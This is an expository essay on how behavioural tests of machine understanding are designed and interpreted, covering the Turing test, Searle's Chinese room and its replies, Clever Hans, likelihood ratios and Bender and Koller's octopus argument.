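# Choosing inputs and outputs that count as evidence of understanding in behavioural tests of machines

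## What a behavioural test of understanding specifies

In a behavioural test of understanding, a tester gives a subject chosen inputs, scores the outputs, and concludes from the scores whether the subject understands something, without examining the subject's internal workings. The subject may be a person, an animal or a machine. School examinations are behavioural tests, and so are most of the tests that researchers give to computer programs that handle language. According to the thesis *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), these researchers have largely treated understanding as the ability to perform tasks that people believe require it.

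The tester has to decide which tasks require understanding, which questions to ask and which answers to accept. These decisions limit what anyone can conclude from the result, so even a perfect score may be almost no evidence of understanding if the questions are badly chosen.

The machines at issue today are mostly language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. By repeating such predictions, a language model can answer a user's question in ordinary language. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) explain in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that these models process text as tokens, groups of characters treated as single symbols, rather than the letters and words a reader uses. A common number such as 100 may be one token.

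Language models now give many answers that would be taken as signs of understanding if a person gave them. For example, a model told that a colleague's only praise for someone was "always on time" can infer that the colleague may not think much of him. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the field "remains deeply divided" on whether a model that draws this inference understands what it reads. Both camps can accept that the answer is correct, but they disagree about what a correct answer is evidence of.

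Much of that disagreement goes back to two papers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) found the question "Can machines think?" too unclear to discuss and replaced it with the imitation game, which most people now call the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a machine and a person, and has to say which is which. The machine does well if interrogators often choose wrongly.

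Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used a thought experiment to argue that success of this sort is not enough. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a book of English rules for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to pass back symbols that seem to them to be answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and he argued that a computer running the same program would not either.

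### The parts of a specification

Turing remarked that his game, with the human player left out, was already common as the viva voce, the oral exam a teacher uses to find out whether someone really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". The oral exam is a convenient model because it involves every question a tester has to settle. Suppose a student has handed in a good essay on natural selection, and her examiners want to know whether she understands what she wrote.

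| Part | What it fixes | In the oral exam |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the subject understands, and how well, if the tester is right | The student understands natural selection at first-year level |
| Input range | The whole set of inputs that the claim is about | Every question on natural selection that a first-year student could fairly face |
| Sample | The inputs that the subject actually gets | Eight questions |
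| Admissible outputs | The kinds of response that the tester will consider | Spoken answers and sketches on the board, but not accent or charm |
| Scoring rule | Which outputs count as success, settled in advance | An answer passes if it gets the mechanism right, in any wording |
| Conditions | The circumstances of the test | Twenty minutes, no notes, nobody prompting |
| Inference | The step from the score to the claim | Seven good answers out of eight, so she would do well on the questions nobody asked, so she understands |

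The same transcript can support a different conclusion if one part of the test changes. If a friend showed her the eight questions the night before, her seven good answers are evidence of little more than a decent memory. If the examiners accept only a choice among four printed options, a student who knows nothing will get a quarter of the questions right on average by guessing. If the claim is that she understands evolutionary biology, eight questions on natural selection cover only a small part of the input range, however well she answers them.

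Tests of machines often claim to measure more than their inputs cover. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) gives the example of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think and want. Many studies claim to measure this ability in language models but use only false-belief tasks, in which the subject must work out what someone with mistaken information will do. Psychologists use the term much more broadly. The paper concludes that passing a few psychological tests does not establish that a machine has the capacity they are named after.

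The inference in the last row of the table has two steps, and critics can attack either one. The first step, from eight answers to the whole input range, is a matter of sampling. A sceptic may suspect that the questions were too easy, too few or already familiar, and more questions might well persuade someone who has the last of these worries. The second step, from success over the whole range to understanding, is philosophical. Searle grants success over the whole range, since he describes a room that answers every question at least as well as a native speaker would, but he still denies that there is understanding inside, so more questions would not change his mind.

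Turing's game has the same seven parts, and he gave reasons for several of his choices. Typed answers keep tone of voice from helping the interrogator. The interrogator may not demand practical demonstrations, because Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty contest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that anyone who runs the test can adjust the length of the conversation, the number of exchanges and the pass mark, although Turing attached particular figures to his forecast.

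### Three things called understanding

Before choosing questions, the tester has to know which kind of understanding the claim is about, because people in this debate use the word in at least three senses.

One sense of understanding is the ability to use a concept correctly across cases. A pupil who understands what a prime number is can recite the definition, but she can also classify numbers she has never considered, give examples on request and notice when someone else's example is wrong. A claim that she understands in this sense is a claim about her outputs over a range of inputs, so a behavioural test addresses it directly. However, the test covers only a sample of those inputs, which may not represent the rest.

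Searle's paper contains a good example of understanding more than a text states, taken from the story-reading programs he was criticising. A man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Any competent reader who is asked whether he ate the hamburger answers no, although this is not stated in the story. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *What does it mean to understand language?* that deep understanding consists of going past the surface meaning of the words to build a mental model of the situation. They hypothesise that the human brain's language system cannot do this alone and has to pass information to regions that deal with minds, objects and places.

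If they are right, then a claim about understanding a language is partly a claim about what goes on inside the subject, and a behavioural test checks it indirectly, by asking questions that a subject without such a model would probably get wrong. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists require more than such a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the symbol-grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990: a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary finds each symbol defined only by other symbols, and at some point the symbols have to connect to perception or to interaction with the world. A test conducted wholly in text does not examine that connection, but a tester could widen the inputs and outputs to include pictures or objects.

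The remaining sense is grasping a meaning with conscious awareness. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quotes, demanded that a machine not only write a sonnet "but know that it had written it", and feel something while writing. Outputs don't show awareness directly, so the tester needs a premise that connects the two, and people who disagree about that premise will draw different conclusions from the same transcript. Turing replied that nobody has direct access to anyone else's thoughts, and that people get by on a polite convention that everyone thinks. He granted that consciousness is mysterious but doubted that the mystery had to be solved before answering his question about machines.

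It is easy to shift from one sense of understanding to another, as Searle did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that his 1980 conclusion was about understanding, but thirty years later he described it as being about consciousness and intentionality (the property of being about something, which thoughts have). The original argument does not directly support the restatement, since one can hold that a program might understand a language without being conscious, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

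Understanding also comes in degrees, which complicates the claim further. Searle wrote that he understood English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all. He accepted these as differences of degree, but said his adding machine was not on the scale at all. A test score does not distinguish partial understanding from none. A subject might score sixty per cent by half understanding, or by using a trick that works six times in ten without understanding anything.

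### Clever Hans

The best-known example of a trick that worked nearly every time is Hans, a horse that a Berlin man named von Osten was exhibiting in 1904. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot, and he appeared to add, divide, read, tell the date and analyse musical chords. As a behavioural test, this had a very large sample and an excellent score. Thousands of people watched, including trainers of circus animals, and none could find a signal. Hans even answered strangers when his owner was away.

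A commission of thirteen men investigated Hans that September. They asked only whether the people questioning him were using tricks, and they found none. They added that unintentional signs of the familiar kinds were absent too. This ruled out fraud and the signals that animal trainers knew about, but left open any signals that trainers did not know about. Many people nevertheless thought the commission had certified a thinking horse. The psychologist Carl Stumpf, a member of the commission, later admitted that he had half expected some kind of faint nasal whisper. Movement seemed unlikely to him because he could not believe that a horse would see what a circus manager had missed.

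Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that settled the question. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) starts from two possible explanations. Either Hans worked out the answers, or he depended on something he got from the people around him. Under both explanations, Hans would tap the right number when the questioner knew the answer, so Pfungst arranged trials in which nobody present knew it.

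Hans was right in 8 per cent of 49 trials with number cards that no person could see, and in 98 per cent of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 out of 31 right. When they repeated the same sums immediately, this time knowing the answers, he got 29 out of 31 right. Pfungst interleaved the two kinds of trial, which answered the objection that the horse had been tired or out of sorts whenever he failed.

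One result shows how thorough such a control has to be. The horse Hans, apparently without help, gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, twice as many as chance would predict. But his keeper was standing by and knew the weekday in exactly those four cases. When Pfungst asked about more remote dates, neither the keeper nor Hans could give the right weekday.

Pfungst then looked for the channel, starting with sight. Wearing large blinders, Hans was right in 6 per cent of the trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner and in 89 per cent of those in which he could. Pfungst kept a separate category for trials in which it was unclear whether Hans could see the questioner. In an earlier series of 108 trials with smaller blinders, 39 were doubtful in this way, and Hans was right in 72 per cent of them. The separate category mattered because von Osten counted doubtful trials as ones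 in which Hans could not see. Under that scoring, Hans got a little over half of the "unseen" questions in the earlier series right, and the obvious conclusion would be that he did not need to see the questioner.

After asking a question, the questioner bent forward slightly and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, which was the signal for Hans to stop. The questioners didn't know they were making these movements. Once Pfungst had learned them, he could make Hans tap any number he liked, or spoil an answer by keeping still.

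Clever Hans's answers were correct, but another thousand correct answers would not have shown whether the horse understood the questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which is about explanations that language models give of language models, draws the moral that a correct output confirms only that the output is correct, not how the subject arrived at it. Pfungst needed a rival explanation, meaning a way of producing the same correct answers without the understanding claimed, stated clearly enough to predict a failure somewhere. He could then build a probe, an input that would bring out different answers depending on which explanation was true. The commission had been sceptical, but general scepticism was not enough to design such a probe.

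Pfungst went too far when he wrote that only a rational process could have explained Hans succeeding when nobody knew the answer. An animal that had memorised a table of small sums would also have passed. His control rules out cues from the questioner but not memory, which is the first thing to worry about with machines.

### Rival explanations for machines

A program may already have the answer stored. Turing described such a case, a machine containing a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on from time to time. This is a practical concern with language models, whose training text is so large that it may well include a published exam question and its answer. The model can then reproduce the answer, or a near copy, whether or not it could have worked it out.

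A program may also be responding to a surface cue, a feature of the input that usually accompanies the right answer but is not what the question is about. Voudouris and his co-authors give the example of image-recognition systems that name objects more accurately than humans but fail when someone alters the picture in ways no human viewer can see. The systems had been relying largely on textures and patterns. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes an arithmetic problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count. A solver that has learned to use every number in a word problem will subtract the five. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that all the models they tried did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this. Those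 models are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones, but the probe is still well designed.

Sometimes a test fails because of the judge. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that simulated conversation, and found that people credited it with understanding however often he explained that it had none. This habit became known as the Eliza effect, and *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) connects it with the present intuition that anything that writes coherently must be able to think. In the terms used above, this is a failure of the scoring rule, because a program without understanding can meet the standard "it seemed to understand me". Turing's interrogator is in a better position than ELIZA's users were, because he knows that one of the two players is a machine and is trying to find out which.

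Hidden help, which explained Hans's answers, can also occur in tests of machines. A tester may word a question so that it partly gives away the answer, or rephrase the question until a good answer appears and then report only that one. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, as it did with Hans.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and a subject may understand part of the material and get through the rest on memory. Failures have rival explanations too. Voudouris and colleagues point out that language models often struggle with sums on large numbers because of how tokens split the digits, and that performance greatly increases once testers minimise this problem. Researchers in animal behaviour have dealt with both misleading successes and misleading failures for a century, and several researchers want AI testing to borrow their methods. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired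 Machine Intelligence* (2026) relays a list of five principles: using control conditions designed to make the subject fail, varying the stimuli, studying the kinds of failure, keeping claims about mechanism separate from claims about behaviour, and suiting the test to the subject's own senses and limits.

### What a correct answer is worth

How strongly an answer counts against a rival can be put as a number. The likelihood ratio of an output is the probability of that output if the subject understands, divided by its probability under the rival explanation:

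likelihood ratio = P(output, if the subject understands) ÷ P(output, if the rival is true)

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of understanding over the rival explanation before the test by the likelihood ratio for each answer gives the odds after the test. This holds if the answers are independent under either explanation, so that one success does not make the next more likely. Real test items are often related, in which case multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence.

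Suppose the rival is a memoriser, and a subject who understands answers each question correctly with probability 0.95, allowing for slips. If the questions are widely used, the memoriser might have stored answers to most of them and be right with probability 0.90. If the questions are new and have four options, it can only guess, and is right with probability 0.25. The last row of the table is for a rival that does exactly as well as a subject who understands.

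| Rival's chance of a correct answer | Ratio for one correct answer | Ratio for one wrong answer | Five correct answers multiply the odds by | Unbroken correct answers needed to multiply the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 86 |
| 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.07 | 790 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no number is enough |

Suppose an examiner starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a machine understands. Five correct answers to the well-worn questions raise her estimate to about 25 per cent, while five correct answers to the new ones raise it to more than 99 per cent. The score is five out of five either way, so someone who saw only the score could not tell the two cases apart.

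Wrong answers also change the odds that the subject understands, but in a less intuitive way. Four right answers and one wrong on the well-worn questions multiply those odds by about 0.6. A score of 80 per cent should therefore leave the examiner slightly less inclined to believe in understanding than she was before, because a subject who understands would rarely get such easy questions wrong, and the memoriser does so twice as often. The same score on the new questions multiplies the odds by about 14.

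Pfungst's counts allow the same calculation with real data. When the questioners knew the sum, Hans answered 29 out of 31 correctly, or 94 per cent. If he could add, he should have done about as well when they did not know it. If he was reading cues, he should then have been right only by accident, about 8 per cent of the time, judging by the number-card tests. A wrong answer to a sum that nobody knew is therefore about fourteen times more probable on the cue explanation. Three such answers shift the odds towards that explanation by a factor of well over two thousand, and Pfungst recorded twenty-eight. When the questioner knew the sum, both explanations predicted the same rate of success. The ratio was therefore 1, and months of successful public performances did not shift the odds towards either explanation.

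A likelihood ratio compares understanding with one rival explanation. The 790 in the table compares it with a memoriser who has to guess at new questions, so it isn't evidence about whether somebody was feeding the subject answers. A tester who wants to exclude hidden help has to work out what outputs it would predict, then choose inputs or conditions for which understanding predicts something different. This is possible for most rivals, since stored answers and head movements fail to produce the right output in some cases. But if a rival predicts the same output as understanding on every input, the ratio is always 1, and no choice of questions will shift the odds against it. Searle designed the man in his Chinese room to be a rival of this kind.

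## Whether any inputs and outputs could be enough: the Chinese room

Searle's paper argued against large claims about fairly modest programs. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories, including questions the stories did not explicitly answer. Besides the man who storms out over a burned hamburger, Searle describes a customer who is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves the waitress a large tip. Most readers will say that this customer ate it. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they held a "script", a stored representation of what people generally know about restaurants.

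Some people concluded that such a machine literally understands the story, and that its program explains how humans understand stories. Searle called this view "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He added in a note that Schank was not committed to the strong view.

### The argument step by step

The Chinese room copies the layout of Schank's program. The man's Chinese writing comes in three batches, and without his knowing it the people outside call the first a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call his rules the program, and the symbols he hands back answers. They also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those in the ordinary way. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

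1. If strong AI is true, running the right program is enough for understanding.
2. A person can run any such program by hand, because its instructions identify symbols only by their shapes.
3. Suppose that the program is so good, and the man so practised, that nobody can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's.
4. He still does not understand a word of Chinese.
5. As far as the program goes, a computer running it has nothing that he lacks.
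6. So running a program is not enough for understanding, whatever the program is.

Searle stipulates the third step. Schank's software fell far short of it, and Searle did not have to show that anyone could write a program that met it. He assumes the best program his opponents could wish for, so that they can't reply that a better one would understand. The English stories provide the contrast for the fourth step, because the man answers equally well in both languages but understands only the English.

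The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea of a person acting as a computer to Turing, who in 1948 described a "paper machine" for chess. This was a set of written instructions that someone could follow without knowing how to play, or even that the symbols stood for chess moves. Searle later used the same arrangement to ask whether the person following the instructions understands.

Searle denied that anything could understand solely because it runs a certain program. He pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no reason to expect more from a simulation of understanding. He thought understanding requires a causal power that brains have, and that this power depends on biology much as lactation does. He still thought that machines can think, because human beings are machines of a kind, and he left open whether something built of other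 materials could think too.

Because of the stipulation in step 3, the man with the rules is exactly as likely as a native speaker to give any particular answer, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 even for harder or less familiar questions. Ned Block's imagined machine, which looks up a stored reply to the conversation so far, is a rival of the same kind.

### A guarantee and evidence

A reader might conclude from this either that the right behaviour does not guarantee understanding or that it is no evidence of understanding.

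If the argument works, it establishes the first conclusion. Searle writes that two systems could both pass the Turing test although only one of them understands. A single possible case of this kind is enough to show that passing does not guarantee understanding, but passing could still be evidence of it. Similarly, if a perfect forgery of a banknote is possible, looking genuine does not guarantee that a note is genuine, but a shopkeeper still learns something by looking, because most forgeries are imperfect.

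The same holds for a tester with several rival explanations to consider. Suppose a machine passes a long, demanding test, and the tester began with the (invented) estimates in this table.

| Explanation | Estimate before the test | Chance of passing | Estimate after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine understands | 20% | 1 | 80% |
| It follows perfect rules without understanding | 5% | 1 | 20% |
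| It uses some cruder trick | 75% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |

Passing the test raised the estimate of understanding from 20 to 80 per cent, so it was good evidence, but only because it ruled out the cruder tricks. Understanding is still four times as probable as perfect rule-following, as it was before the test. A longer test would not raise the estimate above 80 per cent, because that ceiling depends on how probable the tester considered the Chinese room at the start.

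Searle accepted something close to this in discussing what he called the combination reply. His critics asked him to imagine a robot with a computer in its skull that simulated every synapse of a human brain, and whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from a person's. Surely, they argued, everyone would credit it with a mind. Searle agreed that this would be "rational and indeed irresistible", as long as one knew nothing more about the robot. He added that the brain-like design was irrelevant, because the behaviour alone would persuade people. But he argued that once they learned that a formal program accounted for all of the behaviour, they would have no reason left to suppose the robot had a mind.

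So he holds that behaviour is evidence of understanding, but that knowing how the subject works can cancel that evidence. This matters for language models because everyone knows they are programs. If the argument is sound, a language model's perfect score is no evidence of understanding, since the first row of the table was never available. If it is unsound, a tester who learns that a program produced the answers may only have learned how this subject understands. The tester cannot determine from the answers whether the argument is sound, and has to judge the argument itself.

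### The man, the book and the system

The best-known objection is the "systems reply", which Searle first encountered at Berkeley. Its defenders accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say that the whole system understands it. That system includes the man, the rule book, the stored symbols and a supply of scratch paper.

A 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows the appeal of this reply. For four hours, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium do small calculations on binary numbers and pass on the results. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Mickevich's hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking, but somebody or something translated the sentence, and none of the individual students did.

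Searle's answer is to let the man memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the calculations in his head. He can then leave the room and work outdoors. Everything in the system is now inside him, he still understands no Chinese, and so nothing in the system does. (Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, has since argued for the simpler case of addition that a book short enough to memorise would teach its reader to add.)

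John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, rejected the last step. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he calls the person Mr. Hyde and uses the name Dr. Jekyll for the Chinese conversation process that the person carries out in his head. Everyone agrees that Mr. Hyde does not understand Chinese. McCarthy thinks Dr. Jekyll does, provided that certain other conditions for understanding are met.

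McCarthy seems right that the inference needs more support. A person's lack of some ability does not by itself show that every process he carries out lacks it. David Cole made a related point about parts and wholes, also reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia. He imagined that each of his own neurons is conscious and thinks only in Chinese. This would not show that the neurons together fail to produce someone who understands English.

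Searle had anticipated a version of the Jekyll reply and thought it begged the question. He argued that the only reason to believe a second mind is present is that the process passes the Turing test, and whether passing is enough was the point in dispute. He also objected that the reply would imply that his stomach understands things, since it too can be described as processing information.

The first complaint is fair against anyone who has no other reason for believing in Dr. Jekyll. But Searle needs his own reason for saying that the process involves no understanding. His reason is that the process "knows" only that one squiggle follows another, whereas the part of him that handles English knows that the stories are about restaurants. McCarthy's side would deny that the process knows only this much.

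Changing the inputs helps a little. If someone asked the man in English what the Chinese story was about, he could not say, whereas a person who spoke both languages could. The likelihood ratio of 1 therefore holds only for the stipulated inputs and outputs, which are all in Chinese. The man's failure confirms the undisputed point that Mr. Hyde does not understand Chinese, but it is no evidence that Dr. Jekyll does not, because a person who speaks only Chinese would fail the English question too.

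### Cameras, limbs and other minds

Researchers at Yale suggested a larger change, putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera to see through and arms and legs to act with. The program would then have to deal with nails and food as well as sentences about them. Supporters of this "robot reply" say such a robot would understand, even if Schank's computer does not.

Searle first observed that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes part of his case, because they make understanding depend on causal relations with the world as well as on symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from its camera, and some of those he sends out move its legs, but he doesn't know this. He is still matching shapes according to rules, so he concludes that the camera and legs add nothing to understanding.

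Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, found a gap in this answer. The Chinese room argument is persuasive because the man does everything that the machine does and can report that he does not understand. But a robot that behaves as if it sees must have sensors that turn patterns of light into something else. If the man receives only the sensors' output, he isn't doing everything that the robot does, so his failure to see doesn't show that the robot can't see. If he also does the sensors' work, he has to look at the objects, and then he does see.

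This shows that the man cannot stand in for the whole robot, but not that the robot sees. It also makes Harnad's position slightly awkward, since he accepts the systems reply when the system includes a camera but dismisses it as hand-waving when the system includes only a rule book. He distinguishes the two cases because a person can do all of the book's work by memorising it.

Harnad thought that a test should involve sensors and limbs in any case, and he reached this view through the "other minds" reply. According to that reply, we know only from their behaviour that other people understand, so if a computer behaves equally well, we must say that it understands too. Searle briefly dismissed this reply. He was asking what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, and he thought that how we know they understand was irrelevant to that question.

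But the tester is asking how we know, and Searle's remarks about animals contain a better answer. He says people credit dogs and apes with minds partly because they can't make sense of the behaviour otherwise, and partly because they can see that the animals are made of similar stuff to themselves. We likewise have evidence beyond behaviour that other people understand. Nobody seriously thinks a neighbour is a perfect rule-follower with no understanding, so the second row of the table above starts near zero. For a machine it may start much higher, and the same answers then justify less confidence.

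Harnad argued instead that if behaviour is our only basis for crediting people with minds, we should hold robots to the same standard, but that the standard must cover everything people do. People recognise, handle and describe real objects as well as exchanging messages. He therefore proposed the Total Turing Test, in which the candidate must be able to do everything that people can do among real objects and real people, and a person must be unable to distinguish its behaviour from a human's. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, he later arranged such tests in a hierarchy that starts with "toy" fragments of human ability, followed by Turing's typed conversation, the full range of bodily behaviour, and then the internal workings of the body, at which point the test is no longer purely behavioural.

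He also doubted that a machine could pass the typed version without the bodily abilities. He knew of many species that can act in the world without language, but none that has language and cannot act in the world. He found it hard to imagine a machine that could chat coherently about objects "till doomsday" without ever having encountered one. Language models are very nearly such machines, and by 2022, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they were writing college-level essays and passing professional examinations. These achievements fall short of endless conversation, but they weaken his inference from animals.

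Harnad thought that even passing the Total Turing Test would not guarantee that a machine has a mind. He went well beyond Searle in holding that there is no evidence at all that anyone other than oneself has a mind, because any behaviour is equally compatible with a creature that merely acts as if it had one. This is the second of the two conclusions distinguished earlier, applied to people as well as machines.

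The philosopher Larry Hauser thought that a premise leading to this conclusion must be false. In *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993), he asks how the Total Turing Test can be a better test than Turing's if neither provides any evidence. He accepts that passing a Turing test does not prove that a machine has a mind, but says it is strong inductive support. Failing is much weaker evidence that a machine lacks a mind, because animals and small children would also fail, and few people conclude that they have no minds.

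Hauser also poses a dilemma for Harnad about the body. If the ability to use language depends on bodily abilities, a good enough typed conversation already tests both, and the robot is unnecessary. If it doesn't, a machine might understand language without being able to do what bodies do, and it would wrongly fail the Total Turing Test. People who are blind, deaf or paralysed might also fail the test. Harnad replied, about blindness, that it makes sense to model the normal case first.

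A third paper in this exchange, *Peeking Behind the Screen*, takes the first horn of the dilemma much further. It argues that nothing could pass a rigorous typed test unless it had a body essentially like a human one and had lived a human life, so the ordinary Turing test is too hard to be useful. The paper compares it with a "Rock Test" of strength that uses a rock weighing many tonnes. Anyone who passed would certainly be strong, but nobody ever will, so the test can't be used to compare people's strength.

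Hauser's dilemma is a good reason to match a test's inputs to the claim being tested. To test whether a machine can connect the word "cup" with cups, a tester should put some cups in front of it, because otherwise a subject that has only ever handled text might do well. Asking the machine to hammer nails has no obvious benefit if the claim is that it can follow an argument in a newspaper.

### The octopus

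Searle assumes that a machine could give all the right answers without understanding. The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), deny this for machines that learn only from text. They expect such a machine to eventually make mistakes that reveal its lack of understanding, so testers can check for that lack rather than only debate it philosophically.

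Their argument depends on a definition. By "form" they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, or what speakers use expressions to get across. M contains each pair of an expression and an intent that it can evoke. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. They argue that a learner given only expressions has nothing from which to learn the pairing, however much data it gets.

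They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and in time learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

How long the octopus can pass for B depends on the topic. It handles small talk well, since the replies only have to be coherent. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that after similar messages. It cannot build a catapult and does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so A is satisfied only because she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has, the octopus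 has no useful reply.

On this account the likelihood ratio is 1 for small talk, perhaps a little higher for the catapult, and high for the bear. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not avoid detection by storing more replies, because it would need infinitely many: people constantly have new things to say about a changing world. They concede that memorising might still earn high scores on tests that do not require perfection.

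They also give two stricter examples. In one, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no record of what any program does when it runs, and is then asked to run one. In the other, a model is trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that these tests seem "ridiculous" and unfair, but argue that the unfairness comes from what is missing in the training data.

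In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson (2021) object that the bear example doesn't separate two reasons for failing. The octopus has only text, but it also has no experience of the topic. A person with no expertise in fighting bears might do equally badly. Sahlgren and Carlsson put the question to their colleagues, who suggested throwing the sticks at the bear, asked whether bears really live on islands, and wondered whether someone had been drinking on the job. The pair drily concluded that none of their colleagues understood natural language.

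The objection is easier to see when the two factors are separated:

| | Little experience of the topic | Much experience of the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The octopus facing the bear | A model that has read widely about bears |
| Text and the world | Sahlgren and Carlsson's colleagues | A professional bear fighter |

Both subjects in the left-hand column fail, so comparing them doesn't support the idea that text was the octopus's problem. The relevant comparison is in the right-hand column. The catapult example has a similar fault, because a paralysed person could fully understand A's plans and still be unable to build anything.

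Sahlgren and Carlsson add that the octopus could have replied "I'm sorry I have no idea", which would be meaningful but wouldn't help A with the bear. That reply would work once, but A would probably become suspicious if she kept bringing problems that B could have solved. They also argue that if people's intents affect what they write, a learner can pick up those effects from the writing.

The "singleton fallacy" of their title is the assumption that understanding is one uniform thing. They distinguish a structural kind, which enables a subject to produce coherent language, from the ability to identify what words refer to and the ability to interpret other people's intentions. Defining understanding in terms of intents favours the last of these. They argue that it also has an odd consequence, because a simple chatbot that books restaurant tables and sorts customers' messages into a few preset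 intents would count as understanding language more fully than a model with near-human scores in reading comprehension.

Finally, they take up a version of the systems reply. They think that if "real" understanding makes no difference to behaviour, nobody needs to ask about it for most practical purposes. Searle would reject this, because he was asking about that difference. The argument has less force against Bender and Koller, who say the difference does show in behaviour.

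Bender and Koller tried their examples on GPT-2, a language model that was current in December 2019. Its advice about the bear included punching it with a stick and running to the store, and strapping the sticks to one's chest. This belongs in the top right of the table, because the model's training text plainly included bears and sticks. But GPT-2 was a weak model generally. Asked to complete "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. Bender and Koller wrongly argued that no pure language model could do the sum. GPT-3, a model trained on text and described by its makers in 2020, could add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples.

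A defender might answer that text contains worked sums, which show a learner what the symbols do. Bender and Koller make a similar point about Java code on GitHub, some of which consists of tests that pair a program's inputs with its correct outputs. They accept that a learner able to interpret these tests would have part of the meaning. But the more such examples ordinary text contains, the fewer real learners fit their description of a learner that has only form.

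Many leading models also no longer fit Bender and Koller's argument because they learn from pictures, from people's ratings of their answers, and from code that a computer has run and checked. Bender and Koller exempt learners with access to pictures or to signs of successful communication, so these models' advice about bears, good or bad, is not evidence for or against their argument. A direct test would train two models on the same text, give one of them pictures or practice with objects as well, and then give both the same new problems about matters that the text covers well. If learning from text alone is the obstacle, the text-only model should do worse on problems about ropes and coconuts, even though it has read plenty about them.

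The testers would also have to say beforehand which tasks require understanding. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no examples of translation. They admit that if these became as accurate as programs trained on translations, it would seem to contradict their thesis. They would then conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. That may be true, but if testers drew the same conclusion about every task at which a text-only model succeeded, no result could count against the prediction.

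## Letting a human judge choose the questions

Turing let the interrogator choose the questions instead of drawing up a list of tasks that require understanding. The interrogator can raise any topic that fits into typed messages and can decide what to ask next after reading the last answer.

### Turing's design

Turing first described the imitation game with a man and a woman as the hidden players. The man tries to make the interrogator take him for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often in this game as in the first, so his original standard of success compared two error rates. If men fooled interrogators in 40 per cent of games, a machine would have to fool them in about 40 per cent too.

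The better-known figure of 70 per cent comes from Turing's forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. A machine would therefore fulfil the forecast by winning 30 per cent of its games, although it would win 50 per cent if the interrogator guessed at random. Later writers have used both figures as a pass mark, so one machine said to have passed may have met a much lower standard than another.

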